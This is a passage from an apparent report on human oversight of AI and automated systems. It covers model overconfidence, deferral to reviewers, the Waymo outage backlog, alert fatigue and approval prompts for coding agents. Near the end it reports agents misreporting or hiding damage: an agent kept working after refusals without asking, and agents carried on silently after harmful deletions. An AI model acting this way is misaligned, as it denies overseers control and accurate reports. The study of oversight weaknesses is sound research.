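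The model's confidence still partly predicted which problems it would solve. For a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, there is a 71% chance that the model had been more confident about the solved one, compared with 50% for guessing. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance of success, and 5 of the other 70. Anyone who reviewed only the problems with lower confidence would therefore have missed 13 failures. Open research problems are an extreme test, and the model had selected only ones it predicted it would solve.

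The same pattern appears in ordinary programming. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models predicted their success on 1,140 coding tasks. All of them overestimated it, though most predicted which tasks they would solve better than chance. Newer Claude models tended to be less overconfident, while the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

Overconfidence can also get worse as tasks get harder. On one set of command-line tasks in *Blind Spots* (2026), models overestimated their success rates by 13 to 38 percentage points. On a harder set, the range was 15 to 41 because their predicted success rates fell less than their actual ones. A system that uses such predictions to decide which cases reach a person will refer too few of the harder cases, where it needs more help.

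AI agents can remain overconfident even after they finish a task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents estimated whether their completed work was correct. In the worst case, Gemini predicted a 77% success rate when the true rate was 22%. Asking agents to look for bugs tended to produce the best estimates, but the agents were still overconfident.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also found that models were consistently more confident in an answer presented as their own than in one presented as the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer was presented as the user's and as high as 60% when it was presented as the model's. This suggests that models can recognise some errors they do not flag, and that a separate check might reveal them.

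Signs other than stated confidence may work better. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six models questions about a folder of financial documents that mixed relevant and irrelevant files. A model that used up its search budget had to answer with what it had found. GPT-5.6-sol used up its budget in 25 of its 123 answers and was right in 44% of them, compared with 88% of the others. A rule that sent those 25 answers to a person would have flagged 14 of the model's 26 errors.

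This warning sign was missing for other models. Qwen3.8-Max and Gemini-3.1-Pro never used up their budgets, yet they got 32 and 40 of their 123 answers wrong. Sánchez cautions that several of the study's conclusions depend on how the automatic grader scored the answers.

At worst, flagging picks out the cases a model is more likely to have got right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could identify a writer's age from text. For three of them, the more confident answers were less likely to be right, so sending a person the least confident ones would have caught fewer errors than choosing answers at random. This is one narrow task, but a developer who had tested confidence only on other tasks would not have known about the problem.

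*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and two of them had better-calibrated confidence than the human tester. But the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. An organisation that upgrades to a more accurate model therefore cannot assume that its flags have improved too. It has to remeasure, on its own cases, the share of errors that the model flags.

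### How selection changes the reviewer's judgement

Designers often estimate how well people will do from past decisions that people made alone. Bondi and colleagues tested whether people perform the same way when a model defers a case to them. They asked 198 people recruited online to judge whether 80 images that the model had deferred contained an animal. Some images came with a message that the model had deferred, some with the model's prediction, and others with both or neither.

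People were right 61.9% of the time when told only that the AI had deferred, and 58.4% when told nothing. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the message made people concentrate harder because they expected a difficult image, but the experiment did not test this.

Seeing the model's prediction made people less accurate on average. On images the model got wrong, people who saw its prediction without the deferral message were right only 41.9% of the time, which is worse than chance. In the other conditions, people were right on 50.6% of these images.

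The likely reason is that people and the model struggled with the same images. Without seeing a prediction, people were right 66.3% of the time on images the model got right and 50.5% of the time on images it got wrong. Correct predictions often matched what people already thought, while wrong ones tended to come when people were unsure. People were also more likely to follow the model when they had little confidence in their own judgement.

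A safety case that multiplies the machine's error rate by the person's assumes that their errors are independent. If each is wrong 5% of the time, this gives 0.25% of cases in which both are wrong. If the same cases are hard for both, the true figure could be much higher. The volunteers who labelled the Serengeti pictures were right about 96% of the time overall, but that is weak evidence of how they would do on the pictures that are hard for a model.

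The size of these effects probably depends on the task, and Bondi and colleagues do not expect the same pattern everywhere. Their participants were not specialists, and the researchers had selected images so that the model was right about exactly half. Two experts on the Serengeti images also did better when they knew the AI had deferred, although their other results differed.

The mix of cases may also matter. A system that is weak on one kind of case will send people mostly that kind. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) compares this to a multiple-choice exam where the correct answer keeps appearing in the same position, so students begin to doubt themselves and change right answers to wrong ones. Its experiment, in which 226 people made 150 judgements each, compared a skewed selection of cases with a more balanced one. The paper concluded that a skewed selection may change people's accuracy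 and could make the human-machine team perform worse overall.

A reviewer's detection rate depends partly on which cases the system passes on. If the developer changes that selection, last year's rate may no longer apply, even with the same reviewer.

### When many exceptions arrive at once

The deferral rule applies to one case at a time, but exceptions often have a common cause. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had this problem during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

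Waymo's cars can request help from remote staff when the software is uncertain what to do. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the staff respond to these requests rather than watching the cars continuously, and a car can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 staff were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or about one for every 43 cars. That can work well as long as few cars need help at once.

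The power cut affected nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car would sometimes ask remote staff to confirm it was safe to go and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post about the outage, says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog.

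According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, some traffic signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to rise far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars stood still at intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. But if one in ten of the cars had been waiting for an answer at the same time, they would have outnumbered the 70 staff Waymo later reported having on duty for all its cities.

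*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, and one delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes.

San Francisco dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that Mary Ellen Carroll of the city's emergency department described "significant delays in connecting with Waymo" at a city hearing on 2 March 2026. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) says that Waymo apologised at the hearing and said the surge in requests had slowed its responses to both its cars and hotline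 calls.

The backlog did not cause all of this, since a Waymo was already blocking firefighters at the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m., hours before requests surged. The city also says it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

Each request was reasonable on its own, because a short wait is better than a mistake at a junction. But the wait grew with every car that joined the queue. The deferral rule counts that wait as a drawback of review, yet the cars kept sending requests without accounting for the increase.

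Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor management of the queue may have made things worse. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service earlier.

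Waymo called the power outage a "unique challenge". The head of George Mason University's autonomy and robotics center disagreed. In *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), he or she told Axios, "This is not an edge case. California loses power all the time." A situation can be exceptional for the software and still be one the company should expect and staff for.

Since then, Waymo has added an alert that tells staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. At the hearing, the company said it had introduced a system for prioritising problems and more training for hotline staff. It said in its blog post that the confirmation step dated from its early deployment, when it chose to be especially cautious.

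Reducing requests shortens the queue but leaves more decisions to the car. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars usually handle dark signals well, but if a car misjudges a junction without asking for help, it won't flag the error. Asking for help is not always safer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended, after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information.

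Outsiders cannot easily judge this balance. All seven driverless-vehicle companies that Markey questioned refused to say how often remote staff step in. At the San Francisco hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

In August 2026, California's regulator allowed Waymo to expand across the state (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). In November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from freeways because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. Three cars had entered one closure on Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). If those cars didn't ask for help, a larger remote team would have made no difference, because it would have received no request.

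## Why repeated alerts and confirmations stop being read

At least five mechanisms can lead people to dismiss warnings or approve requests without reading them, and they respond to different remedies. A break helps someone whose attention has drifted, but not someone who has correctly learned that an alert is nearly always false. The usual explanation, however, is fatigue. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review of medication alerts, treats alert fatigue as a single phenomenon that includes both frequent overrides and a shift from careful thought to mental shortcuts.

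| Mechanism | What weakens the response | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Time spent watching | People miss more later in a session |
| Rare-target effect | Scarcity of harmful cases | People miss more when the share of harmful cases falls |
| Habituation | Repetition of a message that looks the same | People respond better when its appearance changes |
| Reasoned discounting | A record of false alarms | People ignore unreliable alerts but heed reliable ones |
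| Automation bias | An answer the machine has already given | People's mistakes match the machine's |

### Watching for too long

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare, unpredictable events, declines over a session. This decline is called the vigilance decrement. The psychologist Norman Mackworth measured it in the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could usefully search for submarines.

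In Mackworth's clock test, people spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial, one small step per second. Twelve times in each half-hour the pointer made a double step, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and 26% to 28% in each of the other three. Most of the decline had happened by the second half-hour, so a two-hour limit on shifts would be too late to prevent it. Performance declined much less when people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, or when Mackworth told them whether they had caught each signal.

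*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes vigilance experiments, where a signal such as a double step is gone in a second, from medical screening, where a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A permission prompt also waits for an answer, so someone who answers prompts all day may get tired but can't miss one by looking away for a moment. The vigilance decrement is a more direct threat to people who monitor a continuous stream, such as a safety driver or a programmer following an agent's running commentary. They need short monitoring periods and real breaks, because a better-worded prompt will not help if they have stopped looking at the screen.

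### Missing harmful cases because they are rare

People also miss rare things even when they can look for as long as they like. In an artificial baggage-screening task, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied the share of bags that contained a target. When the share fell from 50% to 1%, the proportion of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, or rare-target effect.

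Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether experts doing their real jobs miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single sitting, where half the cases had cancer. The miss rate was 30% in routine work and 12% in the sitting. Of the 15 cancers missed in routine work, seven were found by all six later readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

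The two settings differed in more than the share of cancers. Radiologists in the sitting knew they were in a study and that no patient would be called back because of their answer, which may have made them more willing to report a cancer. Evans and colleagues accept this limitation but argue that radiologists should, if anything, have been more motivated in the clinic.

The leading explanation is that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they call something a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe an account with two thresholds, one for how much evidence a person needs to identify a target and one for how long they search before giving up. A rise in the first threshold makes people miss more targets but usually raise fewer false alarms. Their ability to tell a target from a harmless object changes little.

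This reasoning is sound up to a point. Suppose a certain shadow is ten times as common in mammograms with cancer as in those without. The shadow means a 91% chance of cancer if half of all cases have cancer, but only a 9% chance if 1% do. A reader who wants to be right as often as possible should report the shadow in the first setting and ignore it in the second. But that is the wrong aim when a missed cancer does far more harm than a needless recall.

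Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute most of the misses to mind wandering, which they tracked in 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. If they are right, the rare-target effect resembles the vigilance decrement more than the two-threshold account suggests, and breaks might help after all.

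The effect has proved hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was to insert bursts of trials with frequent targets and tell people how they had done, but this also increased false alarms. A related idea is to place known cancers among real cases, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that this did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each case.

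Feedback can make people miss more rare targets. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment on spotting road hazards in which people missed more hazards when they were rare, but only if they learned after each trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. Feedback helped Mackworth's watchers, so a remedy for one mechanism can aggravate another. In a simulated mammography task, feedback that exaggerated people's misses instead made them too ready to report cancer.

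Exception-only oversight has an advantage here, because selecting cases can make errors more common among those a person reviews. In the earlier example, where a system flags 500 of its 10,000 cases, errors make up 24% of the flagged cases. If the reviewer had to approve every case, that share would be 2%.

### Getting used to the message

Habituation is the automatic weakening of attention to a repeated message. In one account, the brain forms a model of the message when it first appears and compares later ones with it. If they match, the brain relies on the model and responds less. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres had already dropped sharply the second time people saw a security warning.

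In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days and tracked their eye movements as they looked at images of warnings and ordinary software. Twenty of the warnings always looked the same, while another 20 changed in colour, symbol or movement. With repetition, people's brains responded less and their eyes settled on fewer points. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the overall decline. Attention fell less for the warnings that changed.

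The same researchers then measured what people did. They built an app store and asked students to install and rank three apps each weekday for three weeks on their own phones. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The students had learned to reject any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos. The study included the 102 students who took part for long enough.

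| | Risky apps rejected at the start | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Warning always looked the same | 87% | 55% |
| Warning changed its appearance | 87% | 76% |

Students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so habituation does not require frequent warnings. More than a third of the warnings listed a risky permission, so the rarity of real risks is also unlikely to explain the habituation. Students who installed a risky app came to no harm, and some may have concluded that the warnings did not signal real danger. But this was true of both groups, and Vance and colleagues had assigned students to them at random. The 21-point gap at the end is therefore good evidence that a warning's appearance matters.

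A habituated person may not notice when a familiar message says something new. Vance and colleagues cite an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession before its text changed. Only 14% recognised the change immediately. Such habituation seriously weakens any approval step that shows harmless and harmful requests in the same dialog box.

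Telling people to concentrate is unlikely to solve the problem. In another brain-imaging study, Anderson, Vance and colleagues concluded that habituation is a natural consequence of how the brain works, not a sign of laziness or carelessness. Showing the message less often or changing its appearance should help more, although the students who saw changing warnings still became less careful. If an alert is usually wrong, changing its appearance may get people to read it again, but they will learn again that it is unreliable.

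### Learning that an alert is usually false

Reasoned discounting means giving an alert less weight because experience shows that it is usually false. Unlike habituation, it depends on the alert's accuracy and can be deliberate.

Even when an alert system seems accurate, most of its alerts can be false. Suppose that 1 case in 500 is harmful, and that the system flags 90% of harmful cases and 5% of safe ones. Out of 10,000 cases, it would flag 18 of the 20 harmful ones and 499 of the 9,980 safe ones. Only 18 of the 517 alerts, or about 3.5%, would be correct.

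| Harmful cases that set off the alert | Safe cases that set off the alert | Alerts per 10,000 cases | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 517 | 3.5% |
| 100% | 5% | 519 | 3.9% |
| 90% | 1% | 118 | 15% |
| 90% | 0.18% | 36 | 50% |

Catching every harmful case does little to raise the share of alerts that are right, because safe cases outnumber harmful ones 499 to 1 and produce all the false alarms. For half the alerts to be right, the alert must fire on fewer than 1 in 500 safe cases.

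An alert that is usually wrong can still be informative. In the first row of the table, about 1 in 29 cases with an alert is harmful, compared with about 1 in 4,700 without one. A reviewer with time to check 517 cases should therefore check the 517 that have alerts.

If people don't have that time, a less sensitive alert may prevent more harm. Suppose people stop every harmful case they read about. If they read only a fifth of the 517 alerts, they would stop about four harmful cases. An alert that fired on 60% of harmful cases and 0.2% of safe ones would produce only 32 alerts. If people read four-fifths of those, they would stop about ten harmful cases, even though the alert would miss eight instead of two.

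### What people do with browser warnings

People treat alerts differently depending partly on how reliable the alerts are. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded more than 25 million warnings in the browsers Chrome and Firefox. Malware and phishing warnings, which concern sites that infect computers or trick people into giving up information, were almost never false. Certificate warnings appear when a browser cannot verify a site's identity, which can signal an attack or just a badly configured site. Earlier research had found that a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered certificate warnings because they were badly configured.

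| Share of warnings that people clicked through | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People therefore heeded most of the warnings that deserved it. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found in *Your Reputation Precedes You* that people's browsing history affected how they responded to Chrome's malware warnings, and that they consistently heeded warnings about sites they had not visited before. Past experience of a site gives people a reason to doubt a warning about it, though not always a good one, since attackers can compromise a familiar site.

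Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox users, a difference that the warnings' reliability does not explain. One possible reason is that Firefox remembered when someone had accepted a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who turns back from one site but visits another nine times despite its warning. This person clicks through 50% of warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome while behaving the same way in both. A high click-through rate can therefore reflect how often a system repeats a question that someone has already answered.

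Chrome's most common certificate error made up 56% of its certificate warnings, and people clicked through it 82% of the time. Expired certificates made up 18%, and people clicked through those warnings 57% of the time. People also clicked through the common error faster, with half of the clicks coming within about 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of warning fatigue. But people may also have had good reason to take the common error less seriously, if it was more often harmless. Akhawe and Felt could not tell from their data which warnings were false.

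Extra clicks did little to deter people. Firefox required three clicks to get past a certificate warning, but about 85% of those who reached the last step went ahead. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision when they see the warning and then carry it out.

A later redesign of Chrome's certificate warning had a much larger effect. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), made the safe choice a bright blue button, hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced", and replaced the technical explanation with a short, plain one. In a field experiment, the share of warnings that people heeded rose from 31% to 58%. With the new text in the old design, the share was only 32%, so nearly all of the gain came from the layout. After Google released the new warning, the share rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

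People heeded the new warning, but not because they understood it better. When asked what might happen if they ignored it, 49% correctly chose that a hacker might read their email. The only other option was that their computer might get malware, so this was no better than guessing, though the old text had scored 38%. Felt and colleagues also could not tell real attacks from false alarms, so they do not know whether people became better at avoiding real attacks. The redesign made turning back the easier choice, which is useful when turning back has few drawbacks.

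### Reminders and drug alerts in clinics

Clinical software interrupts doctors and nurses with reminders about recommended care and warnings about prescriptions. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for why clinicians override so many of these alerts, using records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. One was overload, in which people receive more information than they can sort. The other was desensitisation, in which people respond less to a particular alert the more they see it.

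The data covered about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders, while clinicians overall accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient within a year. The number of patients or visits made no difference, so sheer workload does not seem to be the cause.

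About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeated reminders when they had overridden the first one, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. Many of them may have been standing by their first decision. If so, the best remedy is to stop repeating the reminder, or to repeat it only when something about the patient has changed.

Ancker and colleagues found no sign of desensitisation. They followed six newly introduced reminders, and only the one for flu vaccination showed an early peak and then a decline, which may have come from patients who had already had the vaccine elsewhere. This result seems to contradict the phone experiment, in which people grew steadily less careful. One possible explanation is that clinicians were already habituated when the new reminders arrived, because a new reminder looks much like the 4,000 or so others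 a clinician receives each year. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that such heavy exposure could have hidden an effect. They also cite a study in which the response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

The evidence on volume is mixed too. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another, and those who received more reminders may have differed in other ways. They cite an influential review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. When one hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell only from 93% to 86%.

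Some alerts are ignored because they arrive at the wrong moment. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart. One explained, "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal". Even an accurate, new and rare alert could go unread if it appears while the person is busy with something else.

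Frequent false alarms can also lead people to disable the safeguard. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, another 2026 review, found that 30 of 48 studies of alerts reported mainly negative effects, while 14 reported mainly positive ones. In some cases, nurses deliberately turned alarms off.

### Trusting a machine that is usually right

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output without checking it, can make people follow a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Unlike habituation, which takes repetition, it can affect how a person responds to the first recommendation they see. In anchoring, a related bias, people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, Mitchell and colleagues note. They also cite studies in which people took fluent writing or citations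 as a sign that an answer was accurate.

People can become less attentive when the AI they oversee is better. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. Some had help from a high-quality AI, some from a lower-quality one, and some had none. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on the applications and assessed them less accurately than recruiters with the worse AI. The effect came mainly from more experienced recruiters.

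The recruiters may have had good reason to check less, since checking brings less benefit when the AI makes fewer mistakes. But they checked so much less that they lost the advantage of the better AI. This was an early experiment on one task, so it does not show that every improvement in AI makes the joint work of people and AI worse.

Later studies support parts of the finding. The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, described earlier, found that people made less effort when the AI was confident. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it. On tasks that suited the model, it made consultants faster and improved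 their work.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. The meta-analysis did not test whether people putting in less effort caused the losses, and wrongly overriding a good AI would cause similar ones. Still, the results give little reason to expect human review to become more useful as the AI improves.

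Making the machine more accurate therefore does not fix automation bias, although it may still reduce the total number of errors. Asking people to record their own judgement before they see the machine's should help more, because the machine's answer can't anchor that judgement, but it takes up much of the time the machine was supposed to save.

In an approval step, automation bias and reasoned discounting both make people more likely to approve, although the first is too much trust in a machine and the second is too little. A request for approval works as both an alert and a recommendation, since the system has proposed the action. People learn from experience that such alerts rarely matter and that the system's proposals are usually fine.

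### When it is reasonable to ignore an alert

If an alert is wrong 96.5% of the time, ignoring it may be rational. Ancker and colleagues accept that many overrides are appropriate because clinicians have information about their patients that the software lacks.

Whether it is rational to ignore alerts depends on how long each check takes and what harm it prevents. If each check took ten minutes, investigating the 517 alerts in the example above would take 86 hours and find 18 harmful cases, or nearly five hours for each. That time is well spent if the harm is a fatal drug interaction but wasted if it is a duplicate invoice. The doctor spends the ten minutes but the patient suffers the harm, so ignoring alerts can be sensible for a doctor with a full waiting room and still may be a bad policy for the hospital.

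If the checks are not worth the time they take, the fault lies in the alert, and it makes no sense to blame people for ignoring it. If the checks are worth the time but nobody has time to do them, the organisation is at fault. The person is at fault only if they had the time and information to check and chose not to. Someone whose attention has weakened automatically through habituation has not made that choice, and would not meet Sterz and colleagues' condition of self-control, described earlier.

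The rational defence also justifies only ignoring a type of alert that is not worth checking, or dismissing a particular alert after a quick look. It doesn't justify failing to notice that an alert is different from the last hundred. Ancker and colleagues mention probability matching, a tendency to respond to a signal about as often as it proves right. This brings almost no benefit if the alerts to check are picked at random. A person who investigated a random 3.5% of the 517 alerts would read 18 of them and would probably find at most one harmful case.

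Studies vary too widely to support a general claim that clinicians ignore drug alerts, or that they are right to. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) examined 23 studies. Clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts, and reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of those overrides to be appropriate. For warnings about drug interactions, the share judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%.

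Doctors can have a high share of appropriate overrides without reading the alerts. In the example above, a doctor who overrode all 517 would be right 96.5% of the time. A doctor who overrides 95% of the false alerts but 20% of the correct ones is telling them apart, while one who overrides 95% of both is not, yet nearly all of either doctor's overrides would count as appropriate.

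## Approval prompts for AI agents

Much of the evidence on permission prompts comes from coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and run software on their users' computers. A developer using one can face dozens or even hundreds of permission requests a day, most of them for safe, routine commands.

### How a permission prompt works

The language model inside an agent cannot delete a file or send an email by itself. It writes a request for an action, such as running a command, and the program around the model, called the harness, carries it out. The harness then passes the result back to the model, which chooses its next step. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times in one session, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026).

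Before carrying out an action, the harness checks it against rules that may allow it, block it or require a person's approval. Claude Code's manual mode lets the agent read project files freely but requires approval before the agent changes a file or runs most commands. Codex lets the agent edit files in the project folder without approval.

When a rule requires approval, the agent stops and the person sees the proposed action, usually as the text of a command. They can allow it once, allow it and not be asked again about actions of the same kind, or refuse. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code users can also attach a comment when they approve or refuse. A bare yes-or-no prompt is trivial monitoring by the test of Chiodo and colleagues, described earlier. A prompt that accepts comments is more than trivial monitoring, because different comments can lead the agent to do different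 things.

A refusal blocks one action, but the agent may still pursue the same aim in another way. The person often wants this, for example if the agent can finish the task without the sensitive file it asked for, but it can also defeat the purpose of refusing. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting their limits. Salerno and colleagues want tools to let people rule out a whole approach, such as anything that requires their password, as well as a single action.

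*Aegis OS* (2026) replayed the logs of 52 real coding sessions, which contained 28,087 actions. Even with an ordinary list of pre-approved actions, people would have had to answer 8,016 approval requests, or about 154 per session. The count depends on the list the paper assumed, and the paper promotes a system that would reduce the number of requests.

### How standing permissions grow

Someone who runs the same tests twenty times a day has little reason to approve them each time. Choosing to stop further requests avoids this repetition, but it also creates a standing permission, which can cover much more than the action the user was asked to approve.

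Zhong and colleagues give an example in which a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. The approval prompt showed a dense script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched the result. The prompt also offered to stop asking about "sed -i", a command that edits files directly. Codex matches such permissions by how a command begins, so accepting the offer would have let the agent use the same command on other files without asking. Claude Code, by contrast, offers a standing permission only when the prompt can show everything the permission would allow.

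Many developers write broad permissions themselves. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that pre-approved some shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as allowing any command that starts the programming language Python. A Python program can do almost anything the user can, including delete files.

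The 5% and 43% may be shares of all users or only of those with rules, so between a quarter and a half of users had given the agent permission to run almost anything.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) says that *Always allow* choices "silently widen the trusted surface". Each choice may be reasonable when the person makes it, but nothing prompts them to review them all together. The choices can also spread to other people, because an organisation can store permission settings with its shared code and distribute them to all its developers, as Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains.

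Some permissions are hard to take back. Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. After they let Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, read or delete files in a folder, they found no way to withdraw that access within the app. New sessions started without that access, but old sessions kept it if the user returned to them.

Researchers have also proposed systems that use a person's past approvals to learn which actions to allow in future. Salerno and colleagues object that people may have given those approvals because they were tired or had a deadline. A system that learned from such approvals would routinely allow similar actions, even though the person had approved the earlier ones without paying enough attention.

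### What the text of a prompt leaves out

Reading a prompt carefully does not always reveal what the action will do. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in setup.py, so a person has to open the file to see what they are approving.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated between February 2024 and March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. They classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, and the rest as demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Human review contributed to 105 of the 290:

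| Problem with human review | Reports |
|---|---|
| People had let actions run without approval | 80 |
| The prompt did not show what the action would do | 31 |
| Either or both | 105 |

Six reports must therefore have involved both problems. The larger figure mostly concerns people who had switched prompts off, so it is weak evidence about how well people answer the prompts they see. Zhong and colleagues link the two problems, arguing that frequent, uninformative prompts lead people to allow everything. In one case, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could tidy up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

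Public reports cannot show how often any of this happens, because few people post about a prompt that worked and the better-known agents will attract more reports. The 31 cases do show that an attentive person can approve a harmful action because the prompt left out information they needed. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, such a person has causal power but lacks epistemic access.

Prompts for commands tend to be the least informative. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* points out that agents often show a proposed file edit as a "diff", which marks each line that would change, and that some outline a whole plan. But most approval prompts in commercial products show only a command on a single line.

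A person who approves a harmful command may not be able to rely on the agent to report the damage. The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how it reacted. Users permanently lost at least some files in 40% of the cases where the researchers knew whether the files could be recovered.

### The 1,053-tester study

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct test of whether people catch a dangerous request. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

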